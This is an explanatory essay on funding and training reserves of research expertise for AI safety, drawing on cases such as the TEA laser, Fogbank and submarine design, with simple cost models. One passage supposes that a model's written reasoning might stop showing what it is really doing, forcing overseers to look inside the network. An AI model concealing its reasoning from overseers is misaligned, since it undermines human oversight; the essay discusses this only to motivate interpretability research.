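# Keeping research expertise available for AI safety's future needs: training and funding

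## What is a reserve of research expertise, and why might AI safety need one?

AI safety is the study of how to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of its work depends on specialists, such as people who can prove that a program is correct or work out what a neural network is computing. Training them takes years, but the need for them can arise within months.

Demand for expertise can rise quickly, as it did in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise written description of what it must do. The trading firm Jane Street told people for 25 years that it had no interest in the subject, apart from special cases such as hardware design. After AI coding agents began producing large amounts of code that people had to check, the firm started recruiting a formal methods team. It has competition from start-ups such as Axiom and Logical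 Intelligence, and from Anthropic and OpenAI, all of which are now trying to verify the world's software with AI, according to Metz in *Cyber Defence*.

The supply of new researchers adjusts slowly because doctoral training takes years. Among people who earned US doctorates in 2024, the median time from starting the doctoral programme to finishing it was 5.7 years in computer and information sciences and 5.3 years in both engineering and mathematics, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Science and engineering research doctorate recipients*. An employer who wants new PhDs today can hire only people whom someone decided to train five or six years ago.

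*Research capacity* is the people, tools, working groups and teaching that let a field do research and train successors. The people are the hardest part to replace. In *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay about American mathematics, Park (2026) points out that without mathematicians, the books would remain but nobody would be able to read them. Much of that ability is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn through practice and personal contact and that nobody has fully written down.

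A *reserve* is research capacity maintained beyond what current demand would fund, because it may be needed later. In practice, it looks like an ordinary working field that is somewhat larger than its market. A list of retired experts to call in an emergency wouldn't work, since people lose touch with a subject they no longer practise.

The *talent pipeline* is the series of steps through which people enter a field, train, find jobs and become able to supervise others. *Lead time* is the time between deciding that a field needs more experts and having them at work. If the field starts with new graduates, lead time is roughly the length of a doctorate, and those graduates need more years before they can supervise anyone. Retraining a specialist from a neighbouring field may take much less time.

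Money shortens the lead time only up to a point, because experienced people have to do the training. The number of newcomers they can take on, the *supervision limit*, caps a field's growth whatever the budget. AI safety as a whole already shows signs of this strain. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, counts a few dozen people working full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. It also cites an estimate that research fellowships, months-long programmes that pair a newcomer with a mentor, will train around 2,000 people in 2026. The guide describes a field with plenty of early-career people but few experienced managers, where some jobs attract hundreds of applicants and are still hard to fill.

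### Three fields, and what would raise demand for them

An expert in formal verification constructs a proof that a program satisfies its *specification*, a precise description of what the program must do. Experts usually work with a *proof assistant*, software such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that checks every step of the proof. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, gives the example of a payment system that must never process a transaction twice. A tester would try some awkward cases, such as a customer pressing the button again or a network dropping out and resending the message. A proof covers every sequence of events that the mathematical model allows, including ones nobody thought of. It does not cover events outside the model or requirements missing from the specification.

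Proving software correct is slow work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, cites seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines whose proof took 20 person-years and about 23 lines for each line of code. He estimates, in what he calls a wild guess, that a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs.

A rule requiring proofs about critical software would lead many employers to seek out those few hundred people at once. Park wants a similar rule, under which an AI system doing consequential reasoning would have to put the claims that decide the matter into a machine-checkable form. Actual policy has gone less far. According to MeriTalk's *DARPA Accelerating Math-Based Code-Checking Program*, the US military's research agency is promoting formal methods across the armed services through projects of about 24 months each, beginning with the MQ-9 Reaper drone. A doctorate takes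 more than twice as long as one of these projects.

Some proposed AI safety research would use formal verification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes a programme of "guaranteed safety by design", in which researchers would, for example, extract what a trained system has learned and rewrite it as verified code, or build systems out of smaller verified components. It is unclear how much of this will work. In a short profile, 80,000 Hours calls formal verification a potentially high-impact career, but notes that it has only investigated this shallowly.

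Control theory is the mathematics of using feedback to steer dynamical systems, which are systems that change over time. A controller measures the state of the system, compares it with the target, makes a correction and measures again. Suppose a drone tilts *e* degrees from level, and at each step its controller removes a fraction *k* of the tilt. The remaining tilt is (1 − *k*)*e* after one step and (1 − *k*)ⁿ*e* after *n* steps. With *k* = 0.5, the tilt halves at each step. With *k* = 2.5, the controller overcorrects, and at each step the drone tilts 50% further on the other side until it crashes. Only values of *k* between 0 and 2 bring it level. Real problems add gusts, delays and faulty sensors, and control theorists study which designs provably keep the system within its limits despite them.

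Demand for this expertise would rise sharply if regulators or armed forces insisted on guaranteed limits for autonomous systems. *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems* (Camacho, 2026) describes machines that behave unsafely even though every sensor and program works as designed, typically because conditions in the field differ from those the developers modeled. Camacho works for Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools, so he has a commercial interest in the matter. He thinks it is infeasible to prove correctness in every scenario, which suggests that any guarantee would have to be narrower, perhaps that a simple backup controller takes over before the vehicle leaves a safe region.

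Some researchers are applying the same tools to language models. *When control meets large language models* (2026) surveys work that treats a model as a dynamical system and attaches an external controller to monitor its outputs and send corrective signals. Control theory is separate from "AI control", the study of how to use AI systems safely when they may be untrustworthy.

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network and how it produces the network's behaviour. Nobody writes the rules that such a network follows. Instead, training adjusts a great many numbers until the network performs well, and people can't easily interpret those numbers. Park describes a well-known case in which researchers trained a network on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. They found that the network converted addition into rotation around a circle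 rather than memorising the answers, using trigonometric identities that nobody had taught it. Park stresses that the researchers could decode this only because they recognised the relevant mathematics, Fourier analysis. That network was small and simple, though, and existing tools recover only fragments of what goes on in the largest models.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can check that text for problems. If the text stopped showing what the model was really doing, overseers would have to look inside the network, and every large AI company would want interpretability researchers at the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists detecting hidden behaviours, steering models away from harmful outputs and removing dangerous capabilities among the field's safety applications.

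### Unfunded, borrowed and fashionable fields

Fields can fail to supply AI safety with experts for quite different reasons, and a remedy that suits one may be useless for another.

Some research that AI safety may need has no regular funder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which looks at how states could check one another's compliance with a treaty on AI, found that most of the specific technical problems had received little to no work as of early 2025, despite much adjacent research. They have been neglected because the scenario is unusual. A government might tell its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users to collude against the inspector, so the inspector can't use the usual assurances, which rely on trusting one of them. Funders had begun to support this work, with $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of hardware mechanisms and an expected $2–10 million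 announced in 2025 for a broader set. The closest field to recruit from is computer security, but no one else is maintaining a supply of researchers for a field like this, so the funding has to come first and cover posts and teaching as well as projects.

Mathematics and control theory are in a better position because they already have departments, journals and employers, though very little of that exists for the sake of AI safety. Safety funders need to draw the attention of researchers in these fields. *Math for AI safety* (2026) tries to do this by inviting mathematicians to pick an open problem stated in a language they already know, and by pointing them to mentoring programmes and grantmakers. This approach costs little because others have already paid for the researchers' training.

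Relying on mathematicians whose training others fund is also precarious, because a safety funder that hopes to draw on them in the 2030s has no say in cuts made now. Park reports that in 2025 the US administration proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation, a major public funder of American mathematics, by more than half. Congress rejected most of the cuts, but universities had already begun cutting back. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and Chicago announced that it would reduce its doctoral intake by 30 per cent.

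Interpretability has a different problem, which is that its popularity may not last. *Position* (2026), a paper on which safety claims outsiders can check, argues that the largest AI companies, except Anthropic, have retreated from trying to reverse-engineer networks. Its main evidence is that Google DeepMind has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more pragmatic methods. This change in researchers' aims doesn't establish that people are leaving the field. But if they did start to leave, more introductory courses would help very little. Long commitments to a core of experienced researchers, made while the field is still popular, would be useful because they would keep people who can train the next group.

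### Who could pay, and why they hold back

Governments, universities, philanthropies and AI companies could all maintain a reserve, but the benefit comes late, if at all, and goes mostly to others. Suppose, for illustration, that a group of experts costs $4 million a year, and that each year there is a 5 per cent chance of an emergency in which having them ready is worth $200 million to the world. The expected benefit is $10 million a year, so the world should keep the group. But a company that would capture a tenth of the benefit expects only $1 million a year, so declining makes financial sense. Ten such companies could all decline for the same reason.

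In economics, a *public good* is something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) ask whether the idea fits AI safety, which they compare with climate change, nuclear safety and global health. Published research fits the definition well. Trained people fit it less well, because an expert works for one employer at a time. This gives companies a further reason to hold back on training, since a rival can hire away the people they train.

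AI companies have other reasons not to maintain a reserve of expertise. Kleppmann notes that software bugs harm users rather than the developer, so the developer has less reason to pay for the skills that would remove them. Competition discourages this spending further, because a company that prepares for a distant contingency has less money for keeping up with its rivals. Companies also appear to lose less than before by doing without people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) observes that computation now produces more results per dollar than a junior researcher does, so a budget-holder who judges spending by the number of results will train fewer juniors. The paper still recommends investing in more people, because auditing and steering the agents depends on humans who understand the field.

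A government should be the natural funder because it can count benefits to all its citizens, but it works to annual budgets. Park reports that some National Science Foundation programmes learned their actual budgets five months after Congress had approved the money, so they could not reliably promise funding to a doctoral student. Universities depend on such grants and on student demand, and Park reports that they are not replacing staff who retire. Philanthropies can wait longest for results, but there are few of them. *Math for AI safety* names four grantmakers, one of which, the UK's AI Security Institute, is a government body. A foundation that supports a quiet field may also have nothing to show its trustees for a decade.

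### Calls to build expertise early

A few writers have asked for this kind of preparation outright. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans, potentially for decades. They concede that the political will for it does not exist, and so they add a list of things to do now. One part of the list concerns capacity. It asks governments and others to

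- compare the expertise that exists with the expertise a future safety effort will need,
- find experts in adjacent fields who could turn to AI risks,
- create expertise where nobody has it, through public or non-governmental initiatives, and
- build know-how in checking treaty compliance, for instance through pilot projects that use satellite data.

The treaty would itself create a large, sudden demand for expertise. It calls for inspectors, auditors and chip specialists as soon as it takes effect, and for alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) throughout the halt. The list covers unfunded fields and borrowed ones. It doesn't cover keeping a field going once it is no longer popular, and it gives no headcounts, costs or order of priority. Scher and colleagues offer the list as a starting point for discussion, and it is hard to treat it as more than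 that.

Park argues more directly for a reserve. He wants the United States to build redundancy into its mathematical capacity, as it does with critical infrastructure, because nobody can predict which failures will come. He would fund the whole pipeline, from undergraduate programmes to permanent posts, and would stop requiring every project to show an immediate use. The essay is advocacy, and he does not estimate how much redundancy is enough.

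Kleppmann thinks AI may fully automate the writing of proofs within the next few years. If it does, a large reserve of people who write proofs by hand would be a poor use of funding. Jane Street's programmers report that models still need human guidance to complete a complex proof, though the models already let more people use the tools. Even if Kleppmann is right, someone has to decide what the specification should say and whether the property proved is the one that mattered. He expects this to keep requiring expertise, so his forecast affects which skills a reserve should hold more than whether to have one.

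## What is lost when a field shrinks, and how long does it take to rebuild?

When a field loses its funding, its papers, data and much of its code can still be available twenty years later. But when its practitioners leave, the field loses their hands-on skill and their judgement about which problems are promising. Researchers form that judgement partly by watching projects fail, and journals publish few failures. Software also needs maintenance. A proof written for one version of a proof assistant, for example, may not pass the checker in a later one. The ability to train newcomers can be the last thing to be lost. A field can look healthy for years with only its existing staff, but once they retire, nobody is left to teach a new group, even if funding returns.

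Records can also survive after people have lost the ability to use them. Gusterson (2005) describes the scientists who looked after American nuclear weapons once they could no longer test them. They had to work out how to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had sat in filing cabinets for decades, and how to convert old simulation codes.

How much a field loses therefore depends on how far a capable person can get from the written record alone.

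### Copying a laser

The classic study of this question, *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), followed the British physicists who tried to copy a new laser. The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser, announced by a Canadian defence laboratory in early 1970, was a gas laser that worked at much higher pressure than earlier ones. The equipment was cheap, at perhaps £500 to £2,000, and it was easy to tell whether the laser worked. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he interviewed people at all of them.

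He met nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several people had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or phoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve transfers of information he mapped involved someone moving for a long stay. Physicists would often visit once, go home, build something that failed, and then phone or visit again. Two interviewees described trying and failing to learn from a person who had all the particulars but had never built the laser.

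Physics Today's *Q&A* with Collins gives an example of what a visit taught. The circuit diagram showed a large capacitor connected to the top electrode. Someone working only from the diagram would naturally put this heavy object on the bench, and the connecting lead would be too long for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

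Experienced people also knew what didn't matter. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found it couldn't do. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

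Some of the gaps in the written record were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Competing universities answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. So the study doesn't show that a thorough manual would have failed. One later article came close to being one, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory trying to follow it first telephoned its authors, and changed the electrode material as a result. Collins published before the outcome was known.

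Even the most open builders could not have written everything down, because they didn't fully understand the device. One said he had four contradictory theories of how it worked.

Collins warns that his case is not typical. The technique was new, so few of the physicists had picked up the relevant skills as students, and it was experimental, so the skills were unusually visible. He believes that theoretical work also has a tacit side, but he argues this on philosophical grounds rather than from observation. Formal verification has an advantage over laser-building in that anyone can copy a finished proof exactly and have a machine check it, but this advantage does not extend to writing new proofs.

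### Weapons designers and a forgotten material

If skill passes from person to person, a gap of one generation could be enough to lose it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) make this case about weapons designers, using the historical record and the designers' recollections. They argue that if design stopped and nobody trained a new generation, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented", and a country that wanted them again would have to do something closer to inventing than to copying.

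An article in The Independent recounts some of the history. Physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project expected producing the nuclear material to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. This is good evidence that the work took more skill than its theory suggested. It is weaker evidence that such skill can be forgotten, because "uninvention" was a forecast of what would happen if the work stopped.

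Some disarmament scholars would welcome such a loss. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the same two sociologists' definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". A shrinking field can pay its experts to write down what they can before they leave, but it has to keep some people practising to preserve the knowledge that can't be written down.

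The United States has already had to relearn one part of this work. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear stockpile, began refurbishing the W76 warhead, which needed a material known as Fogbank. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, the agency no longer knew how to make Fogbank. It had kept few records when it made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and the production facilities were gone except for a small pilot plant.

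The agency had foreseen the problem. It planned a new plant and allowed two years of trial production to relearn the process. But the plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules, and this halved the time for relearning. In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. The first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008, and the overrun came to $69 million:

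- $22 million to fix production,
- $23 million to develop a substitute material, and
- $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, disputes the popular view that lost expertise explains this episode, arguing that the auditors found terrible mismanagement but did not show that expertise was lacking. GAO gives this argument some support by noting that the plant's start-up and the programme were delayed by almost exactly the same amount of time. Still, the agency had set aside two years for relearning the process before anything went wrong, and people who already knew it would presumably have needed much less. The loss of knowledge made the programme fragile, and poor management then used up the time set aside for relearning.

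Overconfidence also played a part. In 2000 the agency dropped the idea of a substitute material because it had made Fogbank before and was sure it could do so again. In a review of another warhead's refurbishment, also cited by GAO, the agency warned that having made something once often doesn't guarantee being able to make it again.

### How fast a factory forgets

These cases show that organisations forget, but not how fast. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) estimated a rate for aircraft production. It used Lockheed's records of the labour hours that went into each L-1011 TriStar, an airliner the company built between 1970 and 1984. The records were complete for 238 of the 250 aircraft.

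Aircraft makers usually need less labour per plane as they build more, and at first Lockheed did. The 112th plane took about a sixth of the labour of the first. Then orders fell in a recession, and the labour needed per plane began to rise. It was still high in 1980, after production had picked up. A standard learning curve can't explain this, because it measures experience by the total number of planes ever built, which never falls.

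Benkard let experience fade. In his model, the stock of experience *E* in a given month is

*E*ₜ = *δE*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ₋₁

where *q* is the number of planes built and *δ* is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If *δ* is 1, nothing fades and the model reduces to the standard curve. He estimated *δ* together with the effect of experience on labour hours. Because a factory that is doing well may also choose to build more, he relied on variation in output that came from outside the company, such as changes in oil prices and world income. Adding fading to the standard model removed more than three quarters of the variation that it had left unexplained. He also tested a strike in 1977 and the cost of changing the production rate as explanations for the rise, and neither accounted for it.

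His preferred estimate of *δ* is 0.96. After twelve months, 0.96¹², or about 61 per cent, of the factory's experience remains, so it lost roughly 39 per cent each year unless new production replaced it. On his figures, a year with no production would raise the labour needed for the next plane by about 36 per cent, and three years would raise it to about two and a half times its earlier level. These last two figures are extrapolations from his model, since Lockheed never stopped production for that long.

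The model also matters for fields that shrink without closing. If production is steady, experience levels off where each month's gain equals each month's loss, which here is 25 times the monthly output. A factory that builds two planes a month ends up with fifty planes' worth of experience, however many it built before. If research worked the same way, a field cut to half its size would eventually have half as much practical experience, even though its published literature kept growing.

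It would be wrong to apply the 39 per cent to research. Much of Lockheed's loss probably came from staff turnover, which a union agreement made worse. When one job opened or closed, senior workers could move into other posts, and as many as ten people might change places. Benkard's data cannot separate the effect of turnover from that of individuals losing their skills, which may also happen to people who hand their work to AI tools. The programme often lost the machinists Lockheed laid off, whereas a mathematician who moves to another university remains in the field. But research fields lose trained people all the time as doctoral students graduate and leave, and researchers repeat the same task less often than factory workers do. I know of no reason to expect these differences to cancel out, so the rate for research could be well above or below his.

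The finding that applies more readily to other fields is that recent practice counts for more than old practice. A second result is relevant to borrowing experts from neighbouring fields. When Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the same plane, only about 70 per cent of the experience from the earlier versions carried over, and the first shorter plane needed about 25 per cent more labour than another plane of the old type would have. Benkard considered 70 per cent low for such similar products built in the same plants.

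### Needing experts in order to use experts

An organisation that has let its specialists go may not be able to buy in their knowledge when it needs it. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) explains why. The title refers to a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it, which depends largely on what the firm's people already know about related subjects. A firm's own research therefore produces results and also helps it use other people's. The effect compounds, because a firm that drops out of a fast-moving field may miss the developments that should bring it back.

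The laser study fits this account, since the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had. GAO describes a case from the buyer's side, the refurbishment of another weapon, the B61 bomb. Air Force officials said the officer overseeing the work for them lacked the technical and managerial expertise for the job and did not alert them to significant concerns about testing. The Air Force raised those concerns only after most of the tests were over. A regulator with no one on staff who could judge an AI company's evidence about the inside of a model would be in much the same position.

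### Outsiders who managed without help

There is also evidence that people can learn a lot from written sources. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in California ran a secret exercise, the Nth Country Experiment, to find out whether a few capable physicists with no background in nuclear weapons could design one from unclassified sources. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory picked three postdoctoral physicists because they didn't know the subject, and the three came up with a design.

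This counts against any strong claim that knowledge is lost with its practitioners. But the exercise asked only for a design, and the wartime physicists had gone wrong by underestimating everything that came after the physics. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, says a state would need, among other things, specialists in several trades and institutions able to run a large construction project. The three also had doctorates in physics, which gave them all the general training needed to learn the one specialism they lacked. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what happens when the parent discipline shrinks as well.

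The laser case has a similar exception. Collins notes that a British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the device. Both had strong teams already working on closely related problems. NNSA also recovered the ability to make Fogbank. In a reply that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published, NNSA says that it has solved all the production problems and that the new material is at least as good as the old.

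Anyone who rebuilds a field also has an advantage over its founders, because they already know the work can be done. The inventors of the TEA laser had to persist despite written and verbal assurances that it could not possibly work.

### What makes recovery quick or slow

The cases suggest that able people can usually recover lost expertise, but the time they need varies enormously. Someone who had built a simple TEA laser could build another in a few days, while newcomers could spend months on it. Recovery took much longer for Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor, which describes how little energy a crystal loses as it vibrates. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that Western scientists first repeated the measurements in 1999, some 20 years later and after several years of trying. He attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge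 not being passed on. The Russian experts were alive and working all that time, so experts are of limited use unless other people can reach them.

Newcomers also learn faster when they can tell whether they have succeeded. Someone building a laser can quickly see whether it works, and a proof assistant rejects a faulty proof at once. Interpretability and agent foundations (mathematical and philosophical work on what goal-directed agents are and how they reason) have no such check. A researcher can give a convincing account of what a network is doing and be wrong. Newcomers to those fields probably depend more on experienced colleagues to point out their mistakes, which would make the fields harder to restart from papers.

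Those colleagues have limited time. One of the TEA laser's inventors told Collins that requests for lectures and conference appearances had halted his development programme for a year, during which he travelled 86,000 miles. The British laboratory that helped most of the others became harder to approach as enquiries increased. Both cases show the supervision limit in a group of about a dozen laboratories.

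The slowest step in rebuilding a research field is usually producing new supervisors. The median US doctorate in computing, mathematics or engineering takes five to six years, but this understates the wait. Half of graduates took longer, and the figure excludes students who dropped out and the time spent finding funding and a supervisor before enrolment.

Suppose a field has shrunk to five supervisors, each training four doctoral students at a time. A doctorate takes five and a half years, half the graduates stay in the field, and those who stay need three more years before they can supervise. If nobody retires or joins from outside, the field has fifteen supervisors after eight and a half years and forty-five after seventeen. These rates are invented, and recruiting from neighbouring fields would speed up the rebuilding. But whatever the rates, the number of supervisors at every later date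 is proportional to the number at the start. If ten people had stayed instead of five, the field would have thirty supervisors after eight and a half years, and no amount of later funding could make up the difference through doctoral training alone.

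## When is keeping a field alive worth the cost?

A field that keeps more of its people can rebuild faster, but somebody has to pay them through the years when few employers want them. A small model can show how much time those extra people save, and how much that time must be worth to justify the expense. All the numbers in the model are illustrative.

### How much time a reserve buys

Suppose demand for a field has just arrived, there is plenty of money, and nobody joins from neighbouring fields, so that only the supervision limit holds back growth. Each expert trains one successor every three years who stays in the field, and one expert in twelve leaves each year. The field then grows each year by at most

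1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4

or 25 per cent. If employers need 1,000 experts, a field that starts with *N* of them takes

*T* = ln(1000/*N*) / ln 1.25

years to supply them. This comes to 7.2 years from a start of 200 experts and 17.5 years from a start of 20. A reserve of 180 extra experts therefore brings the date forward by about 10.3 years.

These times are optimistic because the model counts newcomers as full experts, able to train others, a year after they start. Suppose they need five years instead and nobody is in training when demand arrives. The field shrinks for four years as people leave and no one replaces them. Its growth then settles at about 12.5 per cent a year, half the earlier rate. Reaching 1,000 experts now takes about 18 years from 200 and about 38 years from 20, so the longer training nearly doubles the time that the reserve saves.

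With or without the delay, the time saved depends on the ratio of the larger group to the smaller one. In the simple version, each doubling saves 3.1 years. Going from 20 experts to 40 saves as much time as going from 100 to 200, at a fifth of the cost.

A reserve of researchers also needs newcomers in the years before it is used. A group of 200 that loses one member in twelve each year has to recruit about 17 people a year to stay the same size. Without them, it would shrink by half in eight years.

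### The break-even rule

Let *C* be the yearly cost of the extra experts, *p* the chance in any year that demand arrives, and *B* the value, when it does, of being ready earlier. Consider a year in which the reserve is still waiting. The funder pays *C*. With probability *p*, demand arrives, the world gains *B*, and employers take over the salaries. With probability *q*, the field becomes useless, perhaps because a better technique replaces it, and the funder stops paying. Otherwise the funder is in the same position a year later, and a discount rate of *r* makes that position worth 1/(1 + *r*) as much today. The total value of the reserve, *V*, is therefore

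*V* = *pB* − *C* + *V*(1 − *p* − *q*)/(1 + *r*)

which rearranges to

*V* = (*pB* − *C*) × (1 + *r*)/(*r* + *p* + *q*)

The second factor is always positive, so the reserve is worth funding if and only if *pB* is greater than *C*. The discount rate and the chance that the field becomes useless before it is needed affect the size of the gain or loss, but they can't turn one into the other. They reduce the expected benefits and costs of later years in the same proportion, because the funder pays only until the field is needed or becomes useless.

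180 extra experts at $200,000 each cost $36 million a year. If the yearly chance of demand is 10 per cent, *B* must exceed $360 million. If the field never becomes useless, the funder pays for ten years on average before demand arrives, which also comes to $360 million before discounting. The threshold for *B* rises to $720 million at a 5 per cent chance and $3.6 billion at 1 per cent.

Four assumptions do most of the work here.

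- **The experts already exist.** If the funder must first spend $500,000 training each of the 180, the reserve has to earn back $90 million, and the discount rate and *q* matter again. With *r* at 3 per cent and *q* at 5 per cent, the threshold for *B* rises from $360 million to about $520 million. So it can be worth keeping a field that would not be worth creating.
- **The funder notices when the field has become useless.** If this takes five years, and *q* is again 5 per cent, the threshold rises to about $450 million.
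- **The chance of demand stays the same.** A funder who expects *p* to jump in a few years may be right to pay through years in which *pB* is below *C*, because an abandoned field won't be there when the chance rises.
- **Demand comes without warning.** *B* is the value of being ready *earlier*, which is less than the whole value of having experts. If a government announces a new rule three years ahead, employers can start training people at once and the reserve adds less. AI tools that speed up training or replace some of the work would also change *B*.

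Nobody has good figures for *p*. One starting point is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, in his essay *Broad Timelines* (2026), of about a one in five chance that AI will transform the world within five years. If the chance is the same each year, that is about 4.4 per cent a year, which would put the threshold for *B* at roughly $820 million. This is a very rough guide, because demand for a particular kind of expert could come well before AI transforms the world, or never come.

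### A comparison using real payrolls

The US Navy once faced this choice with better numbers. After the Virginia class, it had no new class of nuclear submarine to design for several years, the first such gap since nuclear-powered submarines began. It asked RAND, a policy research organisation, whether to keep its submarine designers or let them go and rebuild the workforce later. *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007) found that keeping a core was cheaper. The best number to keep was about 800 designers and engineers if they worked at the Electric Boat shipyard, or about 1,050 if they worked at Newport News. These totals include people whom the remaining work would have employed anyway.

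The full RAND monograph describes a simulation that tracked hiring, departures and experience at each shipyard. When a yard rebuilds its workforce, new staff are less productive and experienced staff lose working time to mentoring them. If Electric Boat let its workforce shrink with demand, the next design would take about three years longer than the planned fifteen. Keeping core staff through the gap in demand would cost about $600 million but cut the total labour bill from $3.9 billion to $3.5 billion. At Newport News, it would cost $900 million and cut the bill from $5.8 billion to $3.7 billion.

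These savings assume that the Navy will certainly need a new submarine, which was reasonable because the old ones wear out on a rough schedule. Spending $600 million to keep a core at Electric Boat would cut the later design bill by about $1 billion, so the spending would pay for itself if the chance of a new design were above 60 per cent. At Newport News, spending $900 million would cut the later bill by about $3 billion, so a 30 per cent chance would be enough. AI safety has no replacement schedule, and funders may have to act on much lower chances. But RAND counted only labour costs, whereas the case for an AI safety reserve rests mostly on the harm that a late response would allow.

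### What to do early and what to leave until later

The break-even rule doesn't show whether specialists are the right thing to pay for. Two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute addressed that question for existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent collapse of civilisation.

In a 2014 essay on when to work on reducing existential risk, Ord argues that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what will help against it. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may find that it was the wrong approach, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

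He would therefore start with work that makes later work more effective, such as finding out which problems deserve attention, building skills and organisations, and bringing in people and money. An early hour spent recruiting others could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research should also begin sooner because it has many stages that must be done in order. He is least certain of this point, and the business examples he knows suggest a head start of only a couple of years. His overall advice was to emphasise preparation during the next decade and specific research in the decades after that.

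Ord's argument only partly supports a reserve. Training people who can train others is the kind of growth he wants early. But his case for building up skills covers only lasting improvements that need little upkeep, and research skill fades without practice. One of his examples of a mistake worth correcting early is building up specialists against one particular risk when more general-purpose labour would be better. His argument therefore favours teaching capacity and broad training over a large standing group of specialists.

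Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a reason to do more specific research early. Nobody knows when a risk will arrive. One more researcher today will make little difference if it arrives late, because many people will have had time to work on it. The difference will be larger if it arrives soon, because the people working today will be a large share of everyone who ever worked on it.

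He put this into a model that compares research useful if human-level AI comes within 20 years with research useful if it comes in the 50 years after that. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argues, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. The value of one extra unit of work is then proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is all the work that the problem will ever receive. He asked colleagues for estimates and used the medians. They thought early arrival 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, and present work 1.5 times as well aimed at it, and they expected the late problem to receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives

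0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3

so extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable.

That calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed the opposite extreme, in which research attracts more research and the total keeps growing exponentially. In that model, work on the late case was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early case. He expects the truth to lie between the two models. The inputs are uncertain, since each median is based on guesses from five to eight people. The ratio in the first model ranges from about 0.12 using everyone's lowest guesses to about 150 using everyone's highest.

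The argument is more reliable than the numbers because experts take so long to train. Ord accepted the point and added a note to his essay saying the effect can be large.

The decade that Ord set aside mainly for preparation ended in 2024, and Cotton-Barratt's early period runs to 2035. Ord's 2026 median date for transformative AI is 2038, so he must now put the chance of it arriving by 2035 at between a fifth and a half. Yet he advised in 2026 that people already working on AI safety probably undervalue projects that take five years or more, including founding research fields, completing PhDs and training students. He estimates that a project that needs five years has a one in five chance of coming too late, so it keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half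 the time after accounting for the risk of being too late.

### Objections to paying for a reserve

With a fixed budget, spending on a reserve leaves less money for urgent work, so the break-even rule needs adjusting. The funder should compare the reserve with the best other use of the money. If urgent projects produce $3 of benefit for each dollar, the reserve must do so too, and in the example *B* would have to exceed $1.08 billion.

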